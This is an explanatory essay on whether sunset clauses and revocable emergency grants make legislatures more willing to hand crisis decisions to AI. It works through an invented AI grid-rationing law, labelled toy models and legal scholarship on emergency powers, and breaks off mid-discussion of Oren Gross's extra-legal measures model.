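# Whether reversible emergency grants encourage more delegation to AI in crises

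## What a reversible emergency grant is

An emergency grant is a decision by a legislature or other authority to give a person, an office or a machine powers it would not normally have, because of a crisis. Many of these grants are reversible, meaning that they end on a set date, can be cancelled, or both. Supporters see reversibility as a protection. Critics suspect that powers that look easy to take back are also easier to approve, so governments may approve more of them. The debate began with emergency laws for presidents, ministers and police forces, and now extends to proposals to let AI systems make decisions in a crisis.

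In an invented example, a January ice storm brings down power lines across a country, and the grid can carry only two thirds of the electricity people need. Controllers have to cut off some districts to keep others on, and they have to redo the plan every few minutes as lines fail and crews repair them. Parliament passes a one-page law that puts an AI system at the national grid operator in charge of deciding which districts get electricity for 90 days. On day 91, the human controllers take the job back.

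### The parts of a grant

That short law has seven parts. The trigger is the event that lets the grant begin. Here it could be a shortfall of more than a fifth of demand, which the energy regulator has to certify. The scope is the list of things the holder may do. The AI may switch districts on and off, but it may not raise prices or touch the lines to hospitals. The holder is whoever exercises the power. With an AI, the holder is harder to identify, because the system makes the choices, the grid operator runs the system, and a minister answers for both.

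According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, nine in ten countries have a constitution that lets the government declare an emergency and specifies the trigger (the conditions for declaring one), the holder (the officials who can declare it) and the scope (the powers that follow). Legislatures also delegate power to government agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that these agencies are often more expert than the legislatures that create them and may also drift from their original goals. For delegation to AI, Caputo would borrow from administrative law, which has rules on when delegation may happen, what it may cover and which procedures keep the holder in line.

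Lawyers call an expiry provision a sunset clause. It ends a law or power at a set time unless someone renews it. That time can be a calendar date or the end of the emergency itself. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, found both kinds in the American Covid laws of 2020, where some provisions ended on September 30 and others lasted as long as the national emergency. Whoever can declare the emergency over, or decline to, controls the length of the second kind.

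The renewal rule determines whether the power continues past its term. Under a plain sunset clause, the power lapses if parliament does nothing, so anyone who wants to keep it has to win the argument again. A conditional sunset clause makes the ending depend on a test. For example, the grid law might lapse unless an audit finds that the AI shortened the blackouts. Underhill and Ayres point out that such a clause comes in two versions. In one, a good audit only permits parliament to renew the law. In the other, a good audit keeps the law in force even if parliament does nothing. If the minister can extend the term alone, by signature, the 90-day limit constrains hardly anyone.

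The power to revoke lets someone end the grant before its end date. Reversion is the return of the old rules and decision-makers, which should follow whether the grant ends early or on schedule. Legal reversion is automatic, but a control room can revert only if there are controllers on shift who still know the network.

### Expiry, revocation and override

People often confuse an expiry date with a power to revoke, but they differ in what happens when nobody acts. Under a grant with a 90-day expiry date, the AI loses its authority on day 90, whereas under a revocable grant with no expiry date, it keeps its authority until somebody is willing to revoke it and take the blame for doing so.

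Override is narrower than either. It is a person's ability to change or cancel one decision. On day 12, a controller sees that the AI is about to cut off a district with a dialysis clinic and keeps the district on. The AI still has its authority and makes its next decision a few minutes later.

A grant can have any of these without the others. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by European science academies for the European Commission, sorts systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the AI recommends and a person has to approve. With a human on the loop, the AI acts within set limits while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the AI runs without routine supervision, though people usually keep the authority to switch it off. An out-of-the-loop system can therefore be fully revocable without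 giving anyone a chance to override it. SAPEA interprets the EU's AI Act as forbidding that arrangement for high-risk uses, even when time is short. The Act's high-risk class includes safety components of critical infrastructure, so a European version of the grid law might well need a controller with an override.

Revocation also has a legal part and a practical part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for contracts that govern AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), treats revocation as a legal kill switch that ends the agent's authority and settles the legal position of whatever it does next. Stopping the software may take more work, because an agent can create sub-agents and someone may have to deal with each one. The paper proposes deriving every sub-agent's credentials from the first agent's, so that cancelling the first agent's credentials cancels them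 all. A copy outside that chain would keep running, but systems inside the scheme would refuse to interact with it.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which concerns AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, adds the requirement that revocation also stop actions already in the queue. Both works are about private users, but this requirement applies fairly easily to governments. A minister who revokes the AI's authority on day 40 also wants to stop the switching orders already queued for day 41.

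### Political cost, and what "more" means

Political cost is what the people who approve a grant expect to lose by approving it, whether in votes, reputation, legal exposure or bargaining power. The actual loss can come much later. During the Covid-19 pandemic, all fifty US governors used sweeping emergency measures, and many state legislatures then took away emergency powers that governors had accumulated over generations. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, regards this backlash as a shortsighted overcorrection. Legislators voting on a grid law in January, while their districts are dark and cold, probably give very little weight to a backlash two years away.

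The critics claim that an expiry date lowers this expected cost. If they are right, delegation to AI could grow. (Delegation to AI means letting a system take decisions or actions that a person would otherwise take, whether or not a person can overrule it.) Parliament might approve more grants, including in blackouts where it would otherwise have refused. It might also make grants broader, letting the AI ration gas and water too because the grant lasts only 90 days. That would be a case of risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard has made each risk seem smaller. Or parliament might keep renewing grants, so that they last longer. A study that counts only new laws would miss the broader and longer grants.

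"More delegation" could mean more than under no grant, under a permanent grant, or under open illegality. Under open illegality, officials take extra-legal measures, meaning that they openly admit to breaking the law in an emergency and submit to public judgment afterwards. A legislature, a court or the public may then excuse them, which is called ratification. The legal scholar Oren Gross has argued for a similar approach.

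Whether reversible grants increase delegation can depend on what they are compared with. Suppose the invented country has one bad blackout at the start of every year for ten years. If parliament can choose only between a permanent grant and nothing, it refuses seven times and approves the grant at the eighth blackout, so the AI runs the rationing for the last three years. If parliament can choose 90-day grants, it approves six, for at most 540 days in total. If there is no law at all, the grid operator illegally switches the AI on in two of the blackouts, for 20 days each, and a minister admits it. All these numbers are invented.

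| Arrangement | Times the AI gets the power | Days with the AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| No grant, and everyone obeys the law | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent grant | 1 | 1,095 |
| 90-day grants, no renewals | 6 | 540 |
| 90-day grants, three renewals each | 6 | 2,160 |
| Open illegality | 2 | 40 |

The 90-day law leads to more delegation to AI than no grant would. Compared with a permanent grant, it produces six times as many grants but about half as many days of delegation, provided parliament lets each grant lapse. If each grant is renewed once, the total is 1,080 days, about the same as under the permanent grant, and three renewals each bring it to about double. Over twenty years of the same pattern, however, the permanent grant reaches 4,745 days, more than the 4,320 days from grants renewed three times each. Compared with open illegality, the 90-day law also leads to much more delegation, although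 the two illegal episodes would now take place under a law with a defined scope and end date.

So a critic and a defender can both be right about the same clause, if the critic assumes parliament would otherwise refuse to delegate and the defender assumes it would otherwise pass a permanent grant. The table also leaves out how broad the grant is and how well the AI rationed the electricity, which matters because more delegation isn't necessarily worse.

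### What AI does in crises now

The invented AI has more authority than the real systems that resemble it. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a software vendor's account of its own product, describes AI agents in live use at CAISO, which operates most of California's grid. One agent reviews the day's outages each night and flags anomalies, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third watches critical outages and raises alerts. None of these jobs involves choosing who loses power.

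Emergency management more widely looks similar. SAPEA lists uses of AI in early warning, damage assessment from satellite images, evacuation planning, social media filtering and chatbots for the public. Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters and Emergencies* (2026) describes AI as promising for information synthesis, communications and planning, with humans still in the loop. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, identified 1,179 available products from 717 companies, with 53 percent of the products intended for the response phase of a disaster.

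Emergency offices use much less AI than is available to them. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which only 11 percent of local and state emergency offices in the US had an AI resource in house, and another in which 79 percent of state offices wanted AI that they were not yet using. These figures may have changed since. Most of the products also need a continuous internet connection, so they may not work in a blackout.

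SAPEA's reviewers would probably object to the invented law. They found that AI does best on frequent, data-rich hazards and worse in situations without precedent, and they advise against referring moral trade-offs to it. Deciding which districts freeze is clearly such a trade-off. Models have improved a great deal since the review came out in December 2025, so its findings about performance are becoming outdated. But the reviewers also doubt that an AI has any mandate to settle conflicts between people's values, and better performance would not give it one.

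### Why some legal scholars expect emergency powers to grow

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives one reason to worry about emergency grants even though AI mostly advises today. Rozenshtein argues that emergency powers used to be limited because emergencies ended, and that AI may keep emergencies from ending by giving adversaries a cheap and constant means of attack. In the lecture's scenario, an attack hits infrastructure such as the power grid. Within hours the president invokes several emergency statutes, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis passes in perhaps 48 hours, but the emergency infrastructure "never gets dismantled" and stands ready for the next crisis.

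In the grid law's terms, this is a failure of reversion, because the legal authority may lapse while the machinery stays. Rozenshtein also raises a problem with the trigger, since the president's own AI systems might one day judge what counts as an emergency. The scenario is a forecast, but emergency powers already have weak endings without AI. By Rozenshtein's count, the US has more than 40 continuing national emergencies. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), describe many American emergency powers as near-blank checks for the executive.

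A different worry is that AI will be the emergency. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make officials comfortable with emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reported that the senator made the declaration in December, although only the president has the power to do so. Grants of this sort give people power over AI, whereas the grid law gives an AI power over people, but both have a holder, a scope and a trigger. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, asks who would pull proposed AI kill switches (the holder), what they would shut off (the scope) and when that would be justified (the trigger).

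### The missing evidence

No published study appears to test whether an expiry date makes voters, legislators or officials more willing to give an AI authority in a crisis. According to SAPEA, there is no evidence yet even on the related question of how much control people should keep over AI in crisis management.

Some studies come close to testing a reversible emergency grant to AI. *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic* reports British surveys from March and April 2020 in which a sunset clause raised acceptance of phone tracking. But the researchers offered the clause only to people who had already called the policy unacceptable, so acceptance could not fall. In a Taiwanese counterpart, *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*, "sunset clause" meant deleting the data after six months, not ending a power. *Artificial Intelligence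 in Government* (2025) does cover AI, in tax, welfare and bail decisions, and 49 percent of its responses favoured less AI in government than at present. Its experiment varied the description of the AI and included no emergency or end date.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), the study closest to reversibility, had only 20 participants. These university students gave an AI agent five everyday tasks, chosen to differ in privacy, stakes and how easily they could be undone. Students regretted delegating when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Unlike these students, who delegated their own errands, a parliament delegates decisions that affect other people, under time pressure and with an election ahead. The nearest evidence for parliaments comes from temporary laws under which only humans held power.

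## Why an expiry date could lead to more grants

Suppose the parliament in the grid example has 100 members. Forty-two would put the AI in charge of rationing permanently, 38 would never do it, and 20 have doubts. The permanent version fails 42 to 58. Then the minister adds a 90-day expiry date. Thirteen doubters change sides, no supporter leaves, and the law passes 55 to 45.

The critics' case depends on that swing, which will happen only if the expiry date wins over doubters without putting off supporters. There are fairly good reasons to expect both.

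### How an expiry date wins votes

An expiry date can win over doubtful legislators because it gives them a second vote. Ending a permanent law takes a majority for repeal, but a temporary law lapses unless its supporters win a majority for renewal.

Legislators bargain over expiry dates. In December 2005 the US Congress was renewing parts of the Patriot Act, the surveillance and policing law it had passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The House of Representatives wanted the most disputed powers to run for ten years and the Senate wanted four. The House offered seven, and the Senate refused. A senator quoted in the Congressional Record (2005) called the four-year limit vital because it guaranteed a review. Representative Boucher, also in the Congressional Record, backed it as the most effective way to keep oversight of the act's most controversial powers. These speeches show that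 doubters ask for expiry dates, but not that anyone would have voted no without one.

Supporters stay because they expect renewal. As Gersen pointed out in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), a lobby will pay for a law according to how long it expects the law to last, whatever end date is printed in it. Legislatures often extend temporary laws and sometimes repeal permanent ones, so the printed date is a poor guide. A supporter of the grid law who is confident of renewal gives up very little by accepting 90 days. (When the Patriot Act's first term was running out, President Bush demanded that Congress make most of it permanent, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *New Life for Patriot Act Is No Bush Win*.)

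The law passes partly because doubters and supporters disagree about what will happen on day 90. The doubters vote for it because they expect the grant to lapse, and the supporters accept the end date because they expect the grant to continue anyway.

An expiry date also makes the vote feel less final. Critics of sunsets argue that they lead legislators to design a short-term fix instead of seeking the best long-term balance between security and liberty, a criticism that Lauenroth (2025) describes but rejects in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*. A member of the invented parliament only has to decide whether this machine should ration electricity until April, rather than whether machines should ration it at all. The narrower decision is also much easier to explain to voters.

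Gersen, a law professor, expected the first vote to be easier too. He distinguished the effort of passing a law from the effort of defending it afterwards, and concluded that a temporary law "almost certainly" takes less effort to pass the first time. Its proponents need more effort later, when they have to pass it again. In a footnote he added that, at least anecdotally, opponents find it easier to stop a permanent law than a temporary law with the same content. This is close to the critics' whole claim, but the evidence for it is only anecdotal.

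An expiry date should win over more doubters when the term is short. Gersen reasoned that when the end date is far away, everyone with a stake in a law should treat it as permanent. A 90-day limit should therefore reduce a doubter's resistance much more than a ten-year limit. Emergency grants tend to have short terms, so the effect should be largest for them.

Gersen also suggested that small interest groups that could never afford a permanent law might be able to get a temporary one because its price is lower, and that legislators might pass more laws at a lower price each. He called these calculations highly speculative. Similarly, a small software firm with no hope of a standing mandate to run a city's ambulances might well get one for the duration of a flood.

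Under the budget rules of the US Congress, members have to offset the official cost of a tax cut, and an expiry date lowers that cost. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argued that sunsets therefore let Congress pass "low-cost legislation". The number of tax provisions due to expire rose from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to more than a hundred about a decade later. Emergency powers have no official cost, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that legislators use expiry dates more when doing so reduces a burden they bear themselves.

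Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a similar problem, in which governments choose between reforming an economy all at once and reforming it in steps, as in Eastern Europe after communism. They showed that step-by-step packages may be easier to start, and that a well-ordered sequence creates groups who want the next step. Under the grid law, the first 90 days would create such groups, perhaps the hospitals that kept their power or the company that runs the software, and they would support the law in the second vote.

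Their earlier model is more worrying. In *The Virtues of Gradualism and Legitimacy in the Transition* (1991), Dewatripont and Roland showed that a government that controls the agenda can win majority approval for a plan that ends up hurting the majority. Voters accept the plan because the government threatens to form a different majority next time and leave them with a worse deal. This is a formal reason to doubt that a second vote always protects the people who asked for it. However, the model is about laying off workers, and it shows only that such an outcome is possible.

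### When the extra grants are welcome

More grants can be a good result. Gersen defended temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognised risks, mainly because legislators know least at the start. A legislature that has to decide again after three years can use what it has learned, and fear has had time to fade. People tend to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so a recent disaster makes the next one seem likelier than it is. A temporary law doesn't correct that mistake, but it keeps it from becoming permanent policy.

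Another reason he gave concerns lobbyists. Companies often know more than legislators and have an interest in hiding what they know. If they have to come back for renewal, legislators can punish them for misleading claims. Venture capitalists do something similar when they fund a start-up in stages and keep the option to stop.

The US Constitution limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit in 1787, arguing that Congress would have to debate the army again, in public, each time the funding came up for renewal. Gersen thought this argument plausible but unproven. If temporary laws are easier to pass, or if legislators examine renewals less closely, a series of short laws could keep a bad policy going as well as one long law could.

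This seems to fit AI in a crisis. Nobody knows much in advance about how a system will ration power in a real ice storm, and 90 days of operation would produce a detailed record. But there would be little to learn from that record if no second storm came. Gersen also warned that people behave differently under a law they expect to end, which distorts the evidence. For example, a vendor hoping for renewal might assign its best engineers to the grid for 90 days and then move them elsewhere.

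Gersen's own main example was disappointing. After September 11, insurers said they could no longer cover terrorism without government help, and Congress agreed to share their losses for three years. The law arrived almost a year after the date when the industry had predicted a crisis, and by then the market had partly recovered. The prospect of a second vote also did not make insurers candid. They told Congress that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, although they had spent years asking for similar federal help with natural disasters. Congress did review the programme when it ran out, and renewed it with higher thresholds and another end date. Gersen concluded that many of the potential benefits were largely unrealised.

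Legislators also sometimes ignore what they learn. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it barely affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concluded from cases like these that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm.

Kysar would reverse his presumption and make laws without an end date the default. One objection to temporary laws is that legislators can't judge in advance which parts of a law should expire, or when. A more basic objection is that Congress makes and enforces its own rules, so it can get around any restraint it places on itself. But Kysar granted that the presumption should be weaker for emergencies and experiments. Using an AI to ration power during a blackout is both, so the two scholars disagree less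 here than their papers' titles suggest.

Gersen assumed that politicians will act when the public is frightened, and asked whether their law should be temporary or permanent. He makes a good case for temporary laws when a legislature is going to hand over the power anyway, but his argument applies much less to a legislature that would have refused a permanent grant.

### When the second vote corrects nothing

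After September 11, legislators who were worried about counterterrorism laws insisted on expiry dates in return for their support. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, Berman (2013) argued that these legislators thereby helped to pass the laws they feared, and that the expiry dates then failed to correct the laws' mistakes, which became entrenched.

Expiry dates are dangerous only if they both help laws to pass and fail to end the bad ones. If they help laws to pass but also end the bad ones, the result is more short experiments, which Gersen would welcome. If they win no votes and never end anything, they do no harm.

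Berman gave two reasons why the second vote fails. Supporters of sunsets wrongly assume that the world will have changed in certain ways by the expiry date, for instance that the crisis atmosphere will have passed and legislators can reconsider calmly. They also overlook the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy.

Both problems could arise with the grid law. On day 85 it may still be winter, and no minister wants to have switched off the AI a week before the next blackout. The grid operator, which wants to keep the system, also has the data on how well it worked. A legislator with doubts who voted yes in January, expecting that it would be easy to vote no in April, may find it almost as hard as it would have been in January. This extends Berman's reasoning, which was about human officials and terrorism, but nothing in it seems to depend on who or what holds the power.

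An expiry date can also win votes for powers it doesn't cover. According to *PATRIOT Act Sunsets* (2004), a summary by the digital-rights group CDT, only 16 of the act's more than 150 provisions were due to expire, and some of the most controversial had no expiry date. Gersen describes the same clause as covering about half of the act's powers, so the share depends on what one counts. Either way, a legislator who voted for the act because of the clause also voted for many powers that had no end date. A carelessly drafted grid law could have the same effect if it ended the AI's authority after 90 days but left its access to every household's smart meter in place.

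### Whether the expiry date is the cause

Lauenroth replied that the critics have mistaken a correlation for a cause. After a catastrophe, Congress will pass a law, and the law will often go too far. Members sometimes suspect they are overreacting, so they add an expiry date. On this account, panic produces both the overreach and the expiry date, and the expiry date does no harm.

The evidence is two laws without expiry dates. In 2001 Congress authorised military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 it authorised the Iraq war. Both laws became too broad. Presidents invoked the 2001 law nearly forty times, against groups in countries from Niger to Yemen, and in 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 law to justify killing an Iranian general. Lauenroth concluded that overreach happens with or without an expiry date.

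That is true, but it doesn't answer Berman, whose claim was that sunsets help some additional laws to pass. Two bad laws that passed without a sunset are compatible with that. The 2001 authorisation is a particularly weak test because only one member of the House voted against it, so an expiry date could hardly have won any more votes. If sunsets do have an effect, it should appear among bills that would otherwise narrowly fail.

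The two laws are also a small sample. Human Rights First's *Myth v. Fact*, an advocacy briefing, counted ten earlier war authorisations with expiry dates, almost a third of the total. The limits included 18 months for Lebanon in 1983 and about five months for Somalia in 1993. A fair test would compare these authorisations with those that had no expiry date. It would also include proposals that Congress rejected, because laws that passed can't show on their own what made them pass.

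One detail in Lauenroth's own account supports the critics. In 2001, members of Congress were reassured by the belief that they could narrow or revoke the authorisation later, and one told colleagues that the president was not getting perpetual authority. The grant had no expiry date, but they may well have found it easier to vote for because it looked reversible. Reversing it turned out to be much harder than they had believed.

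It's also unclear that legislatures always panic. The legal scholar Vermeule notes that critics of emergency laws often conflate two complaints, that a law gives the executive too much power and that legislators passed it in a panic. He disputes the idea that frightened legislators grant the executive unlimited power. In 2001 Congress rejected President Bush's first draft, which would have let him use force to pre-empt any future terrorism or aggression against the United States. A Congress that still bargains under that much pressure might also refuse a grant outright, so an expiry date could affect whether it agrees.

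Lauenroth's and Berman's explanations can both be true of the same legislator. Someone who adds an expiry date because they suspect an overreaction is the kind of worried supporter Berman describes. The important question is how this person would have voted if an expiry date had not been an option, and neither scholar's evidence settles it.

Lauenroth's other, stronger argument is that an expiry date shifts power from the president to Congress. To end a permanent power that the president wants to keep, Congress has to pass a repeal and then override a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber (290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes). But 218 representatives can end an expiring power by voting against renewal, and the president has nothing to veto. Congress can also renew the power with new limits, and the president has to accept the limits or lose the power. Lauenroth's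 main example is Section 702, a US foreign surveillance law, to which Congress added privacy protections at renewal. Even Lynch (2017), a former congressional lawyer who dislikes expiry dates, accepted in *The Virtue of Sunsets?* that the government's bulk collection of phone records might have survived without an expiry date.

Lauenroth's argument is a good reason to prefer a temporary grant to a permanent one, but it is also a reason to expect more grants. If a temporary grant leaves Congress in control, Congress can grant power more often with less risk. Gersen predicted something like this when he argued that Congress should pass more temporary laws when one party holds Congress and another the presidency, because members then have most reason to distrust whoever will carry out the law. Lauenroth's argument does give a reason to think that the additional grants are safer.

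The shift also depends on American institutions. In a parliamentary country, the cabinet usually controls the majority and doesn't need a veto. If the minister's party holds 55 of the 100 seats, it may be able to renew the grid law on day 90 just by telling its members to vote for it. The doubters get their second vote, but it may give them much less power than it would in Washington.

### A simple model

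A small model can separate good additional grants from bad ones. Say that a grant has a probability p of working well, in which case it brings a benefit B. Otherwise it goes badly and does damage L every month for as long as it lasts, which is D months on average. A legislator who wants the best result should approve it if

pB > (1 − p) × L × D

The left side is the expected benefit and the right side is the expected damage. The legislator should therefore approve if p is greater than LD / (B + LD). The longer a bad grant lasts, the larger D is, so the legislator has to be more confident before voting yes.

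Now let the grant expire after T months. If things have gone badly, there is a probability q that the legislature really lets it lapse. Otherwise the grant runs on until month N, the longest it could last, perhaps because the grid will replace its whole control system then. This gives

D = T + (1 − q)(N − T)

In a version of the grid law with invented numbers, B is 40, L is 2, T is 6 months and N is 60 months. A permanent grant that goes badly lasts all 60 months and does 120 units of damage, so a legislator needs p above 120/160, or 0.75. If the expiry date always works, a bad grant does only 12 units of damage, and the threshold falls to 12/52, or about 0.23. If the expiry date works one time in five, a bad grant lasts 49.2 months on average, the expected damage is 98.4 units, and the threshold rises to about 0.71.

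| Arrangement | Expected months a bad grant lasts | Approve if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent grant | 60 | 0.75 |
| Expiry, works 20% of the time | 49.2 | 0.71 |
| Expiry, works 50% of the time | 33 | 0.62 |
| Expiry, works 80% of the time | 16.8 | 0.46 |
| Expiry, always works | 6 | 0.23 |

The threshold falls faster as q rises. Raising q from 0 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.04, while raising q from 0.8 to 1 lowers it by 0.23. Most of the additional grants that an expiry date can justify therefore depend on it being almost perfectly reliable.

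A legislator is voting on a grant that has a 50% chance of working. If the legislator believes that the expiry date always works, they expect a benefit of 20 and damage of 6, and vote yes. If the date really works only one time in five, the expected damage is 49.2, so the legislator has voted for an expected loss of about 29.

The number of grants parliament approves can depend heavily on its beliefs about q. Suppose it considers nine proposals, with p at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. It would approve only two as permanent grants, but seven with expiry dates if it believed that expiry dates always work.

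| What parliament can do | Grants approved | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent grants only | 2 | 32 |
| Expiry always works, and parliament knows it | 7 | 134 |
| Expiry works 20% of the time, and parliament knows it | 2 | 38 |
| Expiry works 20% of the time, but parliament thinks it always works | 7 | −108 |

The same five additional grants are justified in the second row and mistaken in the fourth, because only in the second does the expiry date work as well as parliament thinks it does. The politicians, the proposals and the wording of the law are identical in both rows.

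Even an unreliable expiry date raises the value of the grants that parliament would have approved anyway, from 32 to 38. Lauenroth is right about this benefit. But the five other grants, which parliament approves only because they expire, lose 146 in total. With these numbers, a parliament that trusts expiry dates completely does better than one limited to permanent grants only if the dates work at least about two-thirds of the time.

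Parliament can also trust expiry dates too little. If they always work but parliament believes they work one time in five, it approves two grants and misses five that would have been worth 70 in total. Telling legislators never to trust an expiry date could cause that loss.

Much of the scholarly disagreement is about how high q is and whether legislators judge it correctly. Berman thinks q is low for counterterrorism laws and that worried legislators overrate it. Lauenroth thinks it is fairly high because an expiry date changes who needs a majority. Gersen's examples suggest that it varies from law to law. If so, finding out whether a country has a problem requires measuring how often its bad grants lapse, as well as counting the additional grants.

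The model also applies when an expiry clause covers only part of a law. If provisions with no end date cause half of the monthly damage and the expiry date on the rest is perfectly reliable, the threshold is 0.62, the same as for a clause that covers the whole law but works half the time.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that nobody ever repeals a permanent grant. If parliament had a one in five chance of repealing a bad one after six months, the permanent grant would be exactly as safe as the one with the unreliable expiry date in the table. The safety benefit of an expiry date therefore depends on the gap between how often bad grants lapse and how often legislatures repeal them. Lauenroth's veto arithmetic suggests that this gap is wide for powers an American president wants to keep, but it may be narrow in a parliament where a single party can repeal a grant or let it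 lapse at will.

Good grants can lapse too. Lauenroth concedes that a divided Congress might let a vital power expire, much as it sometimes fails to agree on a budget and shuts down the government. In the model, if a good grant lost half of its benefit by ending early, the threshold with a perfectly reliable expiry date would rise from 0.23 to about 0.38.

An expiry date can't prevent damage that happens at once. If the AI cuts power to a dialysis clinic on the second night, it makes no difference to the patients whether its authority ends in six months or sixty. Adding a one-off loss of 30 to every bad grant raises the threshold for a perfectly reliable expiry date to 0.51. An expiry date does less to justify a yes vote when more of the harm comes early. Immediate damage is probably the most important omission for AI in a crisis, where the worst decisions may come in the first hours.

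Legislators may also weigh different considerations from those in the model. A member who wants to be seen doing something gets credit for the vote immediately, while much of the damage falls on other people or comes after the next election. Such a member would approve too many grants even with an accurate view of q. Renewals also take up time, which the model leaves out. In 2011, as Lynch recalled, House members voted at least seven times to extend three expiring surveillance provisions.

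The model also assumes that an expiry date doesn't change the grant itself. Legislators might write a broader law because it is temporary, a form of risk compensation that would raise L. They might also examine it less carefully, which would lower p. Gersen recognized that less careful scrutiny could undo the benefit of learning, but he found no reason to think that legislators are worse at judging temporary laws.

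The calculation here treats q as known, but real legislators have to estimate it. A legislator who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 can use the average, 0.6, which gives a threshold of 0.58. For surveillance laws or tax breaks, past renewals give legislators some basis for the estimate. There is hardly any record for AI systems with emergency authority, so a parliament voting on the grid law would have to base its estimate of q on laws that gave power to people.

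## The case for keeping emergency measures openly illegal

Gersen, Berman and Lauenroth disagree about what an expiry date achieves, but all three assume that the legislature will pass some law. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, questioned whether it should. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), written after the September 11 attacks, he argued that in an extreme crisis it can be better for officials to break the law openly than for legislators to rewrite it. If the critics of expiry dates are right, an end date makes emergency power easy to approve, whereas Gross wanted to make it hard to use.

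### Breaking the law and admitting it

Gross calls this proposal the Extra-Legal Measures model. The official must believe the illegal act is necessary to protect the country from a calamity, and must admit the act to the public and explain it. The public then punishes or excuses the official, directly or through its representatives.

Punishment can mean resignation, damages, prosecution or impeachment. Ratification can come from the legislature, through an act of indemnity that protects officials from lawsuits and criminal charges, or from voters who re-elect a leader who has confessed. Prosecutors can also decline to bring charges, a jury can refuse to convict, and a president can grant a pardon. If nobody does anything, the official remains liable, much as a law with an expiry date lapses unless the legislature renews it.

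The article's main example is a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a crowded shopping mall. The police are certain that only torture will reveal where it is, and Gross assumes they will torture the suspect whatever the law says. Usually they would then deny it, call it something milder than torture, or argue that necessity made it legal. Gross would keep the absolute ban on torture and have the police admit that they broke it.

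He limited the argument to violent crises such as wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks, and left out economic crises and natural disasters. The model as written therefore doesn't cover the invented ice storm, though it would cover an attack on the same grid. He also declined to define the "appropriate circumstances" for acting illegally, so the official has to judge them.

### Why not write the power into law?

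Gross rejected two better-known approaches. One is to apply the ordinary law unchanged, which he thought naive or hypocritical because governments in serious danger do what they think necessary anyway. Bradley (2013) agreed that this approach seems naive and risks separating the law from what governments do. The other is accommodation, which adjusts the law to the crisis through special statutes, such as the 90-day grid law, or by reading exceptions into people's rights.

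Accommodation depends on keeping emergency rules separate from normal ones. Gross gave several reasons to think that governments can't do this, including that temporary laws tend to be extended and then become permanent. In a footnote written nearly three years before the Patriot Act's expiry dates, he doubted that those dates would make much difference.

Emergency rules also spread to people they were not meant for. After a bomb killed eight British soldiers on a bus in Northern Ireland in August 1988, the government limited suspects' right to stay silent. It presented the change as a measure against terrorists, but the order covered every criminal suspect in Northern Ireland. In 1994 Parliament adopted almost the same wording for England and Wales. Many of the people who objected in 1994 had said nothing in 1988, when the change affected only Northern Ireland. Gross thought six years of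 debate had accustomed the British public to the idea that this right could be limited without much harm.

Officials get used to emergency powers too. Israeli governments rarely used their power to issue emergency regulations before the 1973 war, but from 1974 they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar Gross cites described a "narcotic effect", because ordering strikers back to work was so much easier than negotiating with them.

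People's standards can shift as well. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued harsh emergency regulations, which Jewish leaders there condemned as the work of a police state. Israel kept them after independence, and in 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi and tyrannical. Years later his government reformed part of them but defended the need for special measures.

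These cases show that emergency powers can spread, but not how often they do, because Gross chose them to illustrate the danger and didn't count the powers that ended on time. The limits on the right to silence had no expiry date, so their history is stronger evidence against trusting a promise that a law will apply only to terrorists than against a law that ends by itself.

The grid AI's use of emergency powers could spread in a similar way. After rationing power in an ice storm, it could do so in a heatwave, then during a strike at a power station, and eventually on any evening when demand was high. Each extension would seem like a small step from the last.

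### How uncertainty raises the cost of acting

Officials who break the law don't know in advance whether the public will forgive them. Gross saw this uncertainty as a strength because it makes them hesitate. Under his model, the public also judges a specific act after it has happened, whereas parliament approves a grant of power before anyone has used it.

His article contains no equations, but a simple one captures the reasoning. Let b be the value that the official puts on acting, r the chance of ratification, S the penalty without ratification, and k the cost that the official bears even when forgiven, such as a damaged reputation or a lawsuit. The official acts if

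b > (1 − r) × S + k

Suppose that S is 100, k is 5 and r is 0.7. The expected personal cost of acting is then (1 − r)S + k = 35. An official who values the action at 60 goes ahead, and one who values it at 20 does not. If a law authorised the action, the personal cost would be close to zero and both would act. The illegality therefore deters officials from acting in less urgent cases.

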